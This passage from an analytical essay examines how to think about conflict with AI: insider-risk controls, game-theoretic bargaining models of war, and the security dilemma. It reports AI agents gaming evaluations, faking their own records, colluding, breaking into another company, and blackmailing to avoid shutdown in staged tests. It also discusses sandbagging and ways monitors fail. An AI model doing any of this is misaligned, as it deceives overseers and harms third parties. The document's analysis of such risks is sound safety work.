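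Doctors hold some antibiotics back so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. Developers could similarly keep some tests out of training so that a good result on them remains informative. Health services also watch for new strains and try to limit their spread, and companies could do much the same with newly discovered faults in their models.

OpenAI's agents had read the paper describing their test and made plans to get around it. Bacteria cannot read a hospital's infection policy, so on this point the microbe comparison fails and a comparison with people becomes useful again.

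### An untrustworthy insider

The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001. At one point his superiors asked him to help find the mole. He was dangerous because he had legitimate access to secrets, knew how the FBI looked for spies, had his colleagues' trust, and could hide what he was doing.

On 10 October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced AI models as they would a potentially dangerous insider. In a post on X, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), Nadella (2026) points out that engineers could trace older software's behaviour to a particular piece of code, but nobody can do this with a model. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He stresses that models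 are not necessarily malicious. Any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes, and outsiders can turn it against its employer.

His answer is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on what a model can reach and do must sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them. This principle of computer security dates from the 1970s. He lists seven rules. No important outcome should rely on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can tamper with. Companies should test the whole system continually, decide for themselves what a model may do, and arrange audits that don't rely on the model being audited. They should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start, with an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop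 it mid-task. When something goes wrong, they should promptly tell those affected.

The comparison passes the test on most points. Like Hanssen, AI agents have legitimate access and often know how their employers check on them. They also try to conceal things, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked entries in their own records. Two of Nadella's rules address failures that had already happened. A record that nobody can alter would have prevented those fakes. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence about itself, just as the FBI asked Hanssen to look for the mole. There was too much text for people to read, and Nadella's rule about readable records has the same problem, because such a record only protects people if someone has time to read it.

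The brake has a similar weakness. Somebody has to know when to use it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice their models' break-ins. Containment isn't a new idea either, since neither company meant those models to reach the internet.

AI also differs from a human insider in ways that weaken some familiar defences. Hanssen was one man who had to sleep and risked prison. Companies usually catch dishonest employees because most of their colleagues are honest and somebody speaks up, but none of OpenAI's agents spoke up. Nadella's rule about using different models is meant to prevent this kind of silence, but it works only if the models are really different. The agents on OpenAI's message board ran on two models from the same company and still worked together.

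Insider controls protect the company that applies them, but they protect other companies only if it applies them well. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were intruders. Nadella's rule on disclosure helps a little, and governments have begun to press for disclosure too. The day before Nadella's post, according to NDTV, President Trump's AI task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately.

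Nadella says he is "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", the problem of giving AI the right goals. That is reasonable for a company that buys its models from somebody else. Microsoft also sells AI models and infrastructure to businesses, so it stands to gain if customers conclude that good controls make powerful models safe enough to buy, but the same controls would help customers restrain Microsoft's own models. The larger gap is that the insider comparison works only if people still run the organisation and can shut an insider out. If AI systems wrote the controls, ran the security desk and did the audits, the controls would no longer be independent of the AI they were meant to restrain.

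### Which comparison to use

| Comparison | What carries over | What fails | Plan it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Clashing aims, with no court to enforce a deal | AI has no territory and depends on human industry | Deterrence and treaties |
| Oppressed group | Others control its work and its future | Nobody knows whether it has a grievance | Grant it some freedom |
| Conquistadors | A small force can exploit local quarrels | AI has no base beyond our reach | Unite early and refuse its help against rivals |
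| Hurricane | Harm without intent | An AI looks for gaps in the defences | Forecasts, stronger systems, insurance |
| Drug-resistant microbe | Habits that evade checks survive and spread | Microbes don't plan | Watch for new faults and hold some tests back |
| Untrustworthy insider | Access, inside knowledge, concealment | Copies, no fear of prison, few honest colleagues | Limit access, keep records, separate duties |

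The insider is the best human comparison for the AI systems of late 2026, because AI agents have already shown the features that make insiders dangerous. It is weakest at explaining how a model becomes untrustworthy, and the microbe comparison explains that better. A company board could use both, since the plans they suggest don't conflict. Planning for a slave revolt does conflict with planning for an insider, so a board has to decide how much weight to give the revolt comparison. For now, the evidence of grievance in AI systems is much weaker than the evidence of concealment.

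The comparison should change as the facts change. If AI agents kept operating for weeks after their owners tried to stop them, or controlled money and computers that no person could take back, they would be closer to a rebel army or a small state than to insiders. Plans to deter them or bargain with them would then make more sense than they do today.

### Whether we fear AI because it is unlike us

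Most of these comparisons are with enemies, and Hanson thinks people choose them out of bias towards their own side. Even trivial groupings can produce this bias. In experiments around 1970, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues grouped schoolboys by criteria such as which of two painters they supposedly preferred, and the boys then gave more money to members of their own group.

The 2017 essay in Quillette gives an evolutionary explanation for fear of outsiders. Before laws and courts existed, strangers were often dangerous, so natural selection favoured people who became wary when they found an unfamiliar campsite. The essay argues that we now feel the same wariness towards minds that have given us no reason for it. In ghost stories, dying turns an ordinary person into a psychopath, and in stories about aliens, they cross the galaxy to steal from us. Similarly, people's palms sweat on a glass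 walkway over the Grand Canyon although they are safe.

The essay instead compares AI with dogs, because people bred dogs to serve them and will build AI to do the same. The comparison is fair in that people chose which traits to encourage in dogs. But breeders had thousands of years, and dogs never became cleverer than their breeders. The essay also says that AI will have "whatever emotions we wish to give it", but OpenAI's agents cheated even though nobody there wanted them to. It judged that human-like AI was unlikely to arrive for decades, and that forecast is now out of date.

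Hanson sees bias in the debate itself. After recording 14 conversations about AI risk, he concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of who worries is how strongly people side with humans against machines, which he calls "othering" the AIs. His evidence is that people who side with humans also tend to expect AIs to be stranger and more deceptive, and to think that goodwill keeps the peace among people, while Hanson credits law and competition. But these opinions might go together because one supports another. For example, someone who concludes that AI minds will be very strange has a reason to expect less goodwill from them. Hanson grants that causes can run in both directions.

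Hanson makes a second argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Human cultures have changed enormously, roughly in step with technology and the economy. He expects the pace of change to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so, in which case our own descendants would soon have values we dislike and more power than us. He asks why we should demand control over AI if we don't demand it over them.

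Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step case for AI risk appears above, breaks down Hanson's charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, part of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities). People worried about AI fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson rejects both beliefs and concludes that the extra fear is mere favouritism towards our own side.

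So the charge of bias depends on whether the beliefs are false, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not shown that they are. Hanson expects companies to build AIs that fit into human jobs and so share many human habits. Carlsmith replies that a system can fit a job without sharing our values, and that laws may not restrain AIs once they hold most of the power. He says that if our descendants would have values that horrified us even after careful thought, this would be a reason to worry about them too, rather than a reason to stop worrying about AI.

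Carlsmith still takes seriously Hanson's uncomfortable point that people who fear whatever they don't control may seek ever more control, over future generations as well as machines. History has given us good reasons to be wary of that. But some differences do justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, enjoys murder, you are right to keep your children away from him. Throughout history, prejudice has largely involved people mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones, so the evidence for a particular danger matters a great deal.

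Strangeness can be part of that evidence. Mushroom gatherers leave unfamiliar kinds alone, even though most kinds are harmless, because other people have already tested the familiar ones by eating them. Similarly, we have long experience of how people act when they are angry, frightened or tempted, but very little of how AIs act. Carlsmith argues that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new situation. Those motives could be better than ours or worse, and the wide range of possible behaviour is a good reason to test a system before giving it much power.

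He doesn't think strange motives must lead to disaster. He takes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to claim that they must. Photo-sorting software makes mistakes no person would make, but it is still reliable enough to be useful. Similarly, an AI could have some very odd motives and remain safe if it reliably refused to act against people. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from systems smarter than us.

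A bias towards the familiar might also make people fear AI too little. Today's systems are fluent, polite and often funny, because companies train them to be pleasant to talk to. In another essay in the series, Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and told them that he loved them. After a bear killed Treadwell and his girlfriend, a man who helped to clear the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith writes that AIs will be the reverse, because they will be wearing human costumes.

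Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, and that we may owe some AIs the same respect. But Treadwell refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp, and he could have done both without respecting the bears any less.

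## Work out whether a bargain could replace a fight

Treadwell needed a fence because nobody can make a deal with a bear. People do make deals with dangerous human opponents, and most disputes between states end without war. An AI that can predict what people will do and plan around it might be able to make deals too.

Scholars of war usually ask why anyone fights at all. The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is that wars are costly yet keep happening. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Whatever the war decides, they could have agreed on the same result in advance and kept everything the war destroyed. To explain a war, then, we have to show not only that each side hoped to gain from it, but also what stopped them from finding a settlement both would have preferred.

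In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for it, with an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, which is half of the $100 minus the $20 cost. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

### The range of deals both sides would accept

Goldstein applies this theory to AI, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general arithmetic. Suppose that AI systems and people both want a pot of resources worth 1, such as computing power, money or control of an electricity grid. If they fight, the AI systems win with probability p. The winner takes the whole pot, minus a share d that the war destroys.

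AI's value of fighting = p(1 − d)

People's value of fighting = (1 − p)(1 − d)

The AI does better with a deal than with a fight if its share is above p(1 − d). People do better with a deal if it leaves them more than (1 − p)(1 − d), so the AI's share must be below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which equals p(1 − d) + d. The deals between those two limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, make up the bargaining range.

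If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, and the AI's share can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the AI has only a 10 percent chance of winning, its share can be between 0.08 and 0.28. The range is 0.2 wide in both cases because its width always equals d, the amount that war would destroy and that peace leaves for the two sides to divide.

The two sides can strike a bargain without liking each other or wanting the same things. But the terms depend on their relative strength rather than on fairness, so people could avoid a war and still end up with much less than they have now.

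The formula assumes that the two sides can divide what they are arguing about. An off-switch doesn't look divisible, since people either can turn an AI off or can't. Fearon thinks that sides can nearly always get around this by adding money, linking the dispute to another one or drawing lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell adds that a lottery with the same odds as the war is always better than the war, because it destroys nothing. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, and then the real problem is whether the two sides can trust each other's promises.

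### If the two sides disagree about who would win

Goldstein's first reason a deal might fail is that each side may be too optimistic about winning. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are fighting over. The AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, but people put its chance at 40 percent and their own at 60. The AI will then insist on at least 56 percent of the total (0.7 × 0.8), and people will insist on at least 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8). Those shares add up to 104 percent, so no split can satisfy both sides.

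No deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its own chances of winning exceeds people's estimate of them by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the pot that war would destroy. The more destructive the sides expect war to be, the more they can disagree about those chances and still be able to reach a deal. The largest gap that allows a deal is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the pot and 25 points if it would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy half, no disagreement is large enough to rule out a deal.

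Fearon asks why the two sides don't simply share what they know. Rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. But each has a reason to mislead the other, because a side that looks stronger gets better terms.

Goldstein expects this problem to be worse with AI, partly because much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, where winning and losing look different. AI would also have an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses. For example, a biological weapon can't infect a data centre. People and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same facts, and many people may assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool. If d is 0.2, someone who gives the AI no chance of winning will insist on 0.8 of the pot, and an AI that puts its own chance above 25 percent will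 refuse.

Testing an AI many times would help people judge its strength. But an AI could do badly on purpose, so a poor result wouldn't prove it was weak.

The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they lacked a small piece of information. If they had asked someone at OpenAI whether an automated scorer would review their work, and had believed the answer, they would have lost their main reason for attacking.

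### If one side is getting stronger

Goldstein's second reason is that AI is likely to keep getting stronger, so a deal that suits it today may not suit it next year. People who foresee this may launch a preventive attack, striking now because the other side will be stronger later. Israel did this when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

Suppose there are two rounds, with a pot worth 1 in each. The AI has a 20 percent chance of winning a war in the first round and a 90 percent chance in the second. War destroys a tenth of what the sides are fighting over, and whoever wins a first-round war keeps both pots.

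- **Fighting now.** People have an 80 percent chance of winning two pots, less a tenth. That is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44.
- **Keeping the peace.** The AI might offer people the entire first pot, worth 1. But in the second round it could expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from a war, so it won't settle for less. That leaves people with 0.19, and a total of 1.19 at best.

People therefore attack, although a better deal exists. If people took 1.5 of the two pots and the AI took 0.5, both would be better off than in a war, which is worth only 0.36 to the AI. But to keep this bargain, the AI would have to accept half of the second pot when it could expect 0.81 from fighting for it. People know the AI can't credibly promise to do that.

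This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but neither can trust the other to keep it. Neither side has made a mistake or bears the other any malice. People attack because they correctly forecast how far the AI's chance will rise. If they wrongly believed that it would rise only to 50 percent, they would expect up to 1.55 from peace and would make a deal.

The outcome also depends on how destructive the war would be:

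| Share that war destroys | People's value of attacking now | Most that people can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 30% | 1.12 | 1.37 |

Even in the first row, people would attack only if they expected the AI's chance of winning to rise above about 62 percent. Longer horizons make war more likely. In Powell's version with endless rounds, the balance of power shifts once, after the first round. If the weakening side is patient enough, it attacks whenever the shift multiplied by (1 − d) is greater than d. For a war that destroys a tenth of the pot, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough.

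The same numbers give the AI a reason to wait, because it can expect 0.36 from fighting immediately but at least 0.81 from the second round alone if people leave it in peace. An AI in that position would want people to think it is weak, slow to improve and content.

Some deals change the balance of power. In the Six Day War of 1967, the Golan Heights were hard to bargain over because whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. Goldstein thinks an off-switch and an AI's freedom to improve itself would be similar. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and letting it improve itself even a little would shift some power to it.

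### How fast AI is getting stronger now

METR published two sets of findings on this in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

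The other study, by METR, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the speed-up could come from the company's growing use of AI in its own research. Goldstein named this feedback, in which AI speeds up its own development, as one way power could shift very quickly.

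Some people doubt that such measurements describe real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the charts imply, and improving more slowly. Progress inside those companies is still quick. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. But models are weaker on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

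These figures don't measure an AI's chance of winning a conflict, which could rise more slowly than its test scores because much of a war depends on judgment. Breaking into computers is closer to the kind of task that AI is learning fastest, because an attacker soon finds out whether a break-in has worked. The speed of a shift in power also matters. Goldstein quotes research on preventive war which finds that leaders treat a fast shift as a sign of a large one, and that it leaves them less time to find allies or reach an agreement.

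### If there are no shared limits

Goldstein's third reason is mostly about how bad a war would get. Opponents often limit a war without a formal agreement by stopping at a river or a border, sparing civilians, or avoiding nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the same line. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. For example, if people can win a prize by all naming the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to pick 1.

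Goldstein illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a small game, in which each side does best if both hold back:

| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4 each | AI 0, people 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | AI 0.3, people 0 | 0.1 each |

With these payoffs, a side should fight a total war if it expects one, and should hold back only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. A well-known line can create that confidence.

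Most of the limits people observe in war depend on both sides having the same kind of thing to lose. Each army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities, civilians or borders, and its data centres may be in our cities, so attacking them could kill people nearby. Goldstein fears that a war without these limits would escalate towards total war.

The lack of limits could also make a war less likely to start. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war leaves more to gain from peace, which is one reason nuclear powers are careful with one another. But this holds only if both sides expect to suffer. If a total war would ruin people and harm the AI very little, only people would have a strong reason to settle.

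Some of the bargains humans make in war may have rough equivalents with an AI. For example, people could promise to store a defeated AI's files rather than delete them, much as armies spare prisoners, in return for the AI leaving hospitals alone. Whether the AI would value that promise depends on its goals, so people would first need to know something about them.

### Whether clashing goals lead to war

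Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks people who fear war with AI give too much weight to conflicting goals. In online debates, one of which partly inspired Goldstein's paper, he has pointed out that simple economic models rarely predict violence, even though they assume that strangers care nothing for one another. War is usually more wasteful than trade, so parties who can talk and know roughly how strong they are have a reason to compromise. When Barnett asks people whether genetically engineered humans would fight the rest of us or trade with us, most predict trade. He sees no reason to answer differently for AI, because the theory doesn't depend on shared values.

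Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If it steals them, people may catch it and switch it off, and it will get no more. If it can earn money and buy paperclips, it does better by trading honestly. For this reason, he would give such an AI some legal rights. He thinks a war with AI is plausible but not what we should expect by default.

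Barnett is right that a difference in values isn't enough to explain a war, and many frightening stories about AI offer no further explanation. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that the usual ways of keeping a bargain may be missing. People may not be able to know whether an AI that agrees to peace today will take everything once it is stronger. The two-round example has the same problem. Dai also suggested that an AI might put its chance of winning at 99 percent while people put their own at 50 percent. In that case, no deal would satisfy both sides unless the war would destroy at least about a third of the pot.

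Another critic objected that some of these settlements would be extortion. If an AI could profit from a disaster, paying it not to cause one may be better for both sides, but the same AI, or a different one, could later ask for more. An AI might also gain from doing harm secretly when an open threat would be too risky because it would give the AI away. Nobody can negotiate with an opponent they don't know about. The companies that AI agents broke into in 2026 mostly learned of it afterwards, so this gap in Barnett's argument matters in practice.

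The theory also assumes that whoever decides on war suffers its losses. Fearon deliberately sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Goldstein worries that politicians might start a fight with AI systems to distract voters who had lost their jobs to AI, as some historians think Argentina's rulers tried to distract their public with the Falklands war in 1982. Such politicians might reject a settlement that would be good for their country.

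### If the AI is too strong to need a deal

A far stronger AI might not bother to bargain with people, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. Goldstein leaves such systems out, but we can use the formula to see what happens as AI approaches that level of strength. The table gives people's share of the pot.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least that people would accept | Most that people could get |
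|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | about 1% | about 2% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |

Some deal is possible as long as war destroys anything, but the deal is worth less to people as the AI's chance of winning rises. Once the AI is certain to win, the most people can get is a deal worth as much as the damage they could do, and they may not get even that. In Powell's basic model, one side makes a single offer that the other can take or leave, and the side making the offer keeps everything that peace saves. An AI that could dictate terms would offer people only what they could expect from a war, which in the last row is nothing.

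Barnett answers that total wealth could grow. If AI made the world a hundred times richer, 2 percent of the total would be twice all the wealth that exists today, and he thinks people could retire comfortably on a modest share. He also argues that weak groups are seldom worth attacking because they rarely get in the way. Hunter-gatherers today rarely obstruct anybody's plans, and few people attack them on purpose, but they have still lost most of their land. A small share is also safe only while the stronger side keeps the agreement, and an AI certain of victory would lose little by breaking it.

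People's bargaining position is therefore strongest while AI still depends on their power stations and chip factories, because a war would then harm it greatly. Nobody knows how long that dependence will last. One reader of Goldstein's paper doubted that the range of moderate AI power is as wide as Goldstein thinks, and at the pace METR reports, AI could cross even a wide range quickly.

### Whether Goldstein's remedies would work

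Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work inside, and war games involving AI. The results wouldn't have to be very exact. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, a bargain is still possible when their estimates of who would win differ by up to 25 percentage points.

Even that may be difficult. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster.

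Better information can also make a war more likely. Powell notes that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became less willing to settle with him. In the two-round example, people attack because they accurately forecast the AI's growth. Measurement helps when the two sides disagree about their strength, but when the problem is a shift in power, it has to be combined with a limit on growth.

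Goldstein would limit how fast AI improves and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the two-round example, these limits work if they keep the AI's chance of winning in the second round below about 62 percent. People would then have no reason to attack first, and the AI would have less to gain by waiting.

Some people in the industry want something similar. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text at an early stage of training, and thezvi's *AI #196* reports that it wants other companies to do the same, so that everyone can use the figures to pace development. But sharing these figures wouldn't itself limit development, and companies are meanwhile giving AI a larger part in their research. A cap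 would do little if only one company observed it.

A cap could also cause conflict. A strong AI that wanted to improve would see the cap as a loss and might resist it as it would resist an off-switch. A cap would be much easier to introduce early, while the AI is too weak to refuse.

To create more shared limits, Goldstein suggests separating civilian AI systems from military ones, giving some AI systems bodies, and granting them a territory such as Antarctica. Another suggestion, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" that sets out the penalty for each act of war. For example, people could name the cluster of computers they would destroy in return for an attack on a particular city.

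The price list is the most practical of these, because it needs no agreement from the AI. But it deters only an AI that cares about those computers, and one with copies elsewhere might not. Territory is riskier. It would give both sides a border to respect, but handing it over would itself shift power by giving AI the base beyond people's reach that it now lacks.

**Keeping AI systems divided.** Goldstein also suggests building AI systems on many different designs, so that they find it hard to act together, and tying each one to a particular country. Schelling describes a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because nobody in the mob wants to go first. Dividing AI systems would lower their side's chance of winning but make a settlement harder to reach, since an agreement with one group wouldn't bind the others. It could even help start a war between countries if each had its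 own loyal AI.

Countries that trade with each other have more to lose from war, and Goldstein hopes the same would be true of humans and AI. The model supports this, because lost trade adds to the cost of fighting, and a higher cost was enough to prevent an attack in the two-round example. The benefit would shrink as AI came to need people less.

Goldstein's last proposal is to bring AI systems into democratic politics or give them a democratic state of their own, relying on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. That finding comes from democracies with human voters, who can't be copied. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win an election, so a democracy would need a rule about copies before it could admit AI systems.

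All of these deals would also need a reliable partner on each side. Companies replace their models within months, and a new model has no obvious reason to honour an old one's promises. A company can also retrain or delete a model the day after making it a promise, and no court would stop it. For now, developers can most easily keep small promises. For example, they could tell agents that reporting an impossible task will never count against them, and then make sure that training never punishes it. The agents at OpenAI had instead learned that cheating on a hard task was rewarded.

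## Check whether preparing would provoke the conflict

A company might tell its AI agents that it means them no harm while it installs faster off-switches and trains its staff to use them. Those steps are sensible if the agents might turn on people, but they also make the company's promise hard to believe. An agent that can plan might take them as a sign that people are about to strike, and act first. An official who prepares for a conflict out of fear therefore has to ask whether the preparations could help to cause it.

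### How fear alone can start a fight

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes listed three reasons why people fight when no government restrains them: gain, reputation and "diffidence", his word for distrust. A farmer who wants only his own field may still attack a neighbour, because the neighbour might attack him and striking first is an advantage, and the neighbour may be reasoning the same way.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling describes a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other is afraid. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

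In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, so that both arm or strike. Jervis thought the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. A city wall is plainly defensive, for example, but a tank can be used to defend a border or to invade.

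Precautions against AI differ in the same way. Strong locks on a bank's payment system are like the wall, because they affect an agent only if it tries to break in. A switch that deletes every copy of a model is more like the tank, because it works best if people use it before the model acts. A switch kept for emergencies also looks the same to the model as one that somebody plans to use soon.

### How sure each side has to be

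We can calculate how much trust peace requires by adapting Goldstein's game about limited and total war so that each side chooses between attacking and holding back. Each side still gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 0.3 and its victim gets 0. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 0.4q from holding back and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) from attacking. Holding back is therefore better only if q is above 0.5, as in the original game.

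Now suppose that striking first becomes more rewarding, and a lone attacker gets 0.38. Peace is still the best outcome for both sides, but each now has to be about 83 percent sure of the other before holding back makes sense. The necessary confidence also depends on how badly the victim of a surprise attack does:

| Lone attacker gets | Victim gets | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
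| 0.2 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.38 | 0 | 83% |
| 0.38 | 0.05 | 71% |
| 0.38 | 0.09 | 33% |

In the last row, a first strike is as tempting as in the third, but the victim does almost as well as in an open fight. A side that can absorb a surprise attack can therefore risk trusting an opponent it has doubts about, which would be too dangerous if a single blow could ruin it.

Two doubts can together make attacking the better choice even when neither would do so alone. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is hostile whatever they do. They are still 90 percent sure of peace, which is enough to make peace the better choice even in the third row. But suppose they also think there is a 10 percent chance that a peaceful AI would misjudge them and strike out of fear. Their confidence drops to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and attacking becomes the better choice.

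A faster off-switch may also raise only people's reward for striking first. To hold back, the AI would then still need just 50 percent confidence that people will do the same, but people would need 83 percent confidence in the AI. An AI that understands this has more reason to doubt them.

### When precautions change an AI's mind

In the two-player version of Saklakov's model of an agent that people might shut down, people either trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Each side knows what the other stands to gain. Saklakov finds that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, because people expect a betrayal and shut it down first, and the AI, expecting that, has no reason to cooperate. If a takeover would leave the AI worse off, trust and cooperation can last, because people would only lose a useful system by shutting it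 down.

Even then, peace is possible but not certain. Saklakov says the game has a dangerous outcome as well as a peaceful one, and people who merely suspect an AI may still shut it down.

Saklakov holds the AI's incentive fixed but notes that it would rise if the AI expected an attack. The one-agent model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the agent that values each step's reward at 99 percent of the one before would lose 30 steps' worth of reward by taking over. Taking over is then worth 69. If people shut the agent down with a chance of 0.1 percent per step, cooperating is worth 91, so it cooperates. If they become nervous and the chance rises to 1 percent, cooperating is worth 50.3, so it takes over. It switches when the chance passes about 0.45 percent.

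Other preparations make conflict less likely. If better security raised the cost of a takeover from 30 steps to 60, taking over would be worth 39, and the agent would cooperate even with a 1 percent chance of shutdown. Preparing can therefore provoke or prevent a fight, depending on which of these numbers it changes.

Whether a faster shutdown switch would provoke conflict also depends heavily on which agents people shut down. The model gives every cooperating agent the same chance of shutdown, however well it behaves. If operators stopped only agents that broke known rules, a well-behaved agent would have little to fear from a faster switch. At present, though, companies retire well-behaved models whenever they have better ones.

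The assumption that both sides know each other's incentives is the hardest to meet. Saklakov argues that calculating whether a complex agent would gain from a takeover may be impossible for any practical computer. People would have to guess, and governments have made bad guesses before.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American officials expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. After American spy satellites photographed the launch sites, an intelligence estimate in September 1961 cut the number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now put it at about four, which means the United States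 was well ahead.

The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the American lead, and the world came close to nuclear war. Historians still argue about how much his other motives mattered, such as protecting Cuba from invasion. But American fear of a Soviet lead that didn't exist helped cause the crisis.

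Underestimating a threat can be just as disastrous, as Britain and France found in the 1930s. Jervis compared the two patterns in a 1976 book. Firmness discourages an opponent who wants to expand but alarms one who is already frightened, while concessions encourage the first and reassure the second. A government therefore has to find out which kind of opponent it faces before choosing a policy, and in 1961 the photographs made the United States safer than another hundred missiles would have.

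### Whether today's AI would notice

Preparations can provoke only an opponent that notices them and cares. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein, the philosopher whose theory of war the previous section used, argue that AI systems already have many of the necessary skills. Claude, for example, knows that it is an AI. But Salib and Goldstein still class today's systems as "low-power", meaning that people can reliably control them.

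An agent usually knows only what it learned in training, what is in its instructions and what it comes across while working. If a ministry holds a drill for an AI emergency in March, an agent that starts a two-hour task in April won't be alarmed unless it reads about the drill and connects it to its task. Khrushchev, by contrast, had spies and advisers to inform him and years to worry about what he learned.

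Agents respond to safeguards they encounter or imagine. Models in the staged tests resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to fool a scorer that didn't exist. That attack is the closest AI has come to a missile gap, because an exaggerated belief about the other side's defences led to a real attack. But the agents were concerned with a test score, not their survival, and no drill or new weapon had provoked them.

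For now, fear of provoking AI is a weak reason to put off a precaution. It will become a stronger reason if companies run agents for months, let them keep memories and put them in charge of their own security. Human fears can also reach AI systems more slowly, through the text they learn from.

### Whether writing about hostile AI makes AI hostile

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and some of it describes AI turning on people. A model playing an AI assistant might then behave like the AIs in that text, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is strong, any published plan for a conflict with AI may be making the danger worse, along with novels, films and safety research.

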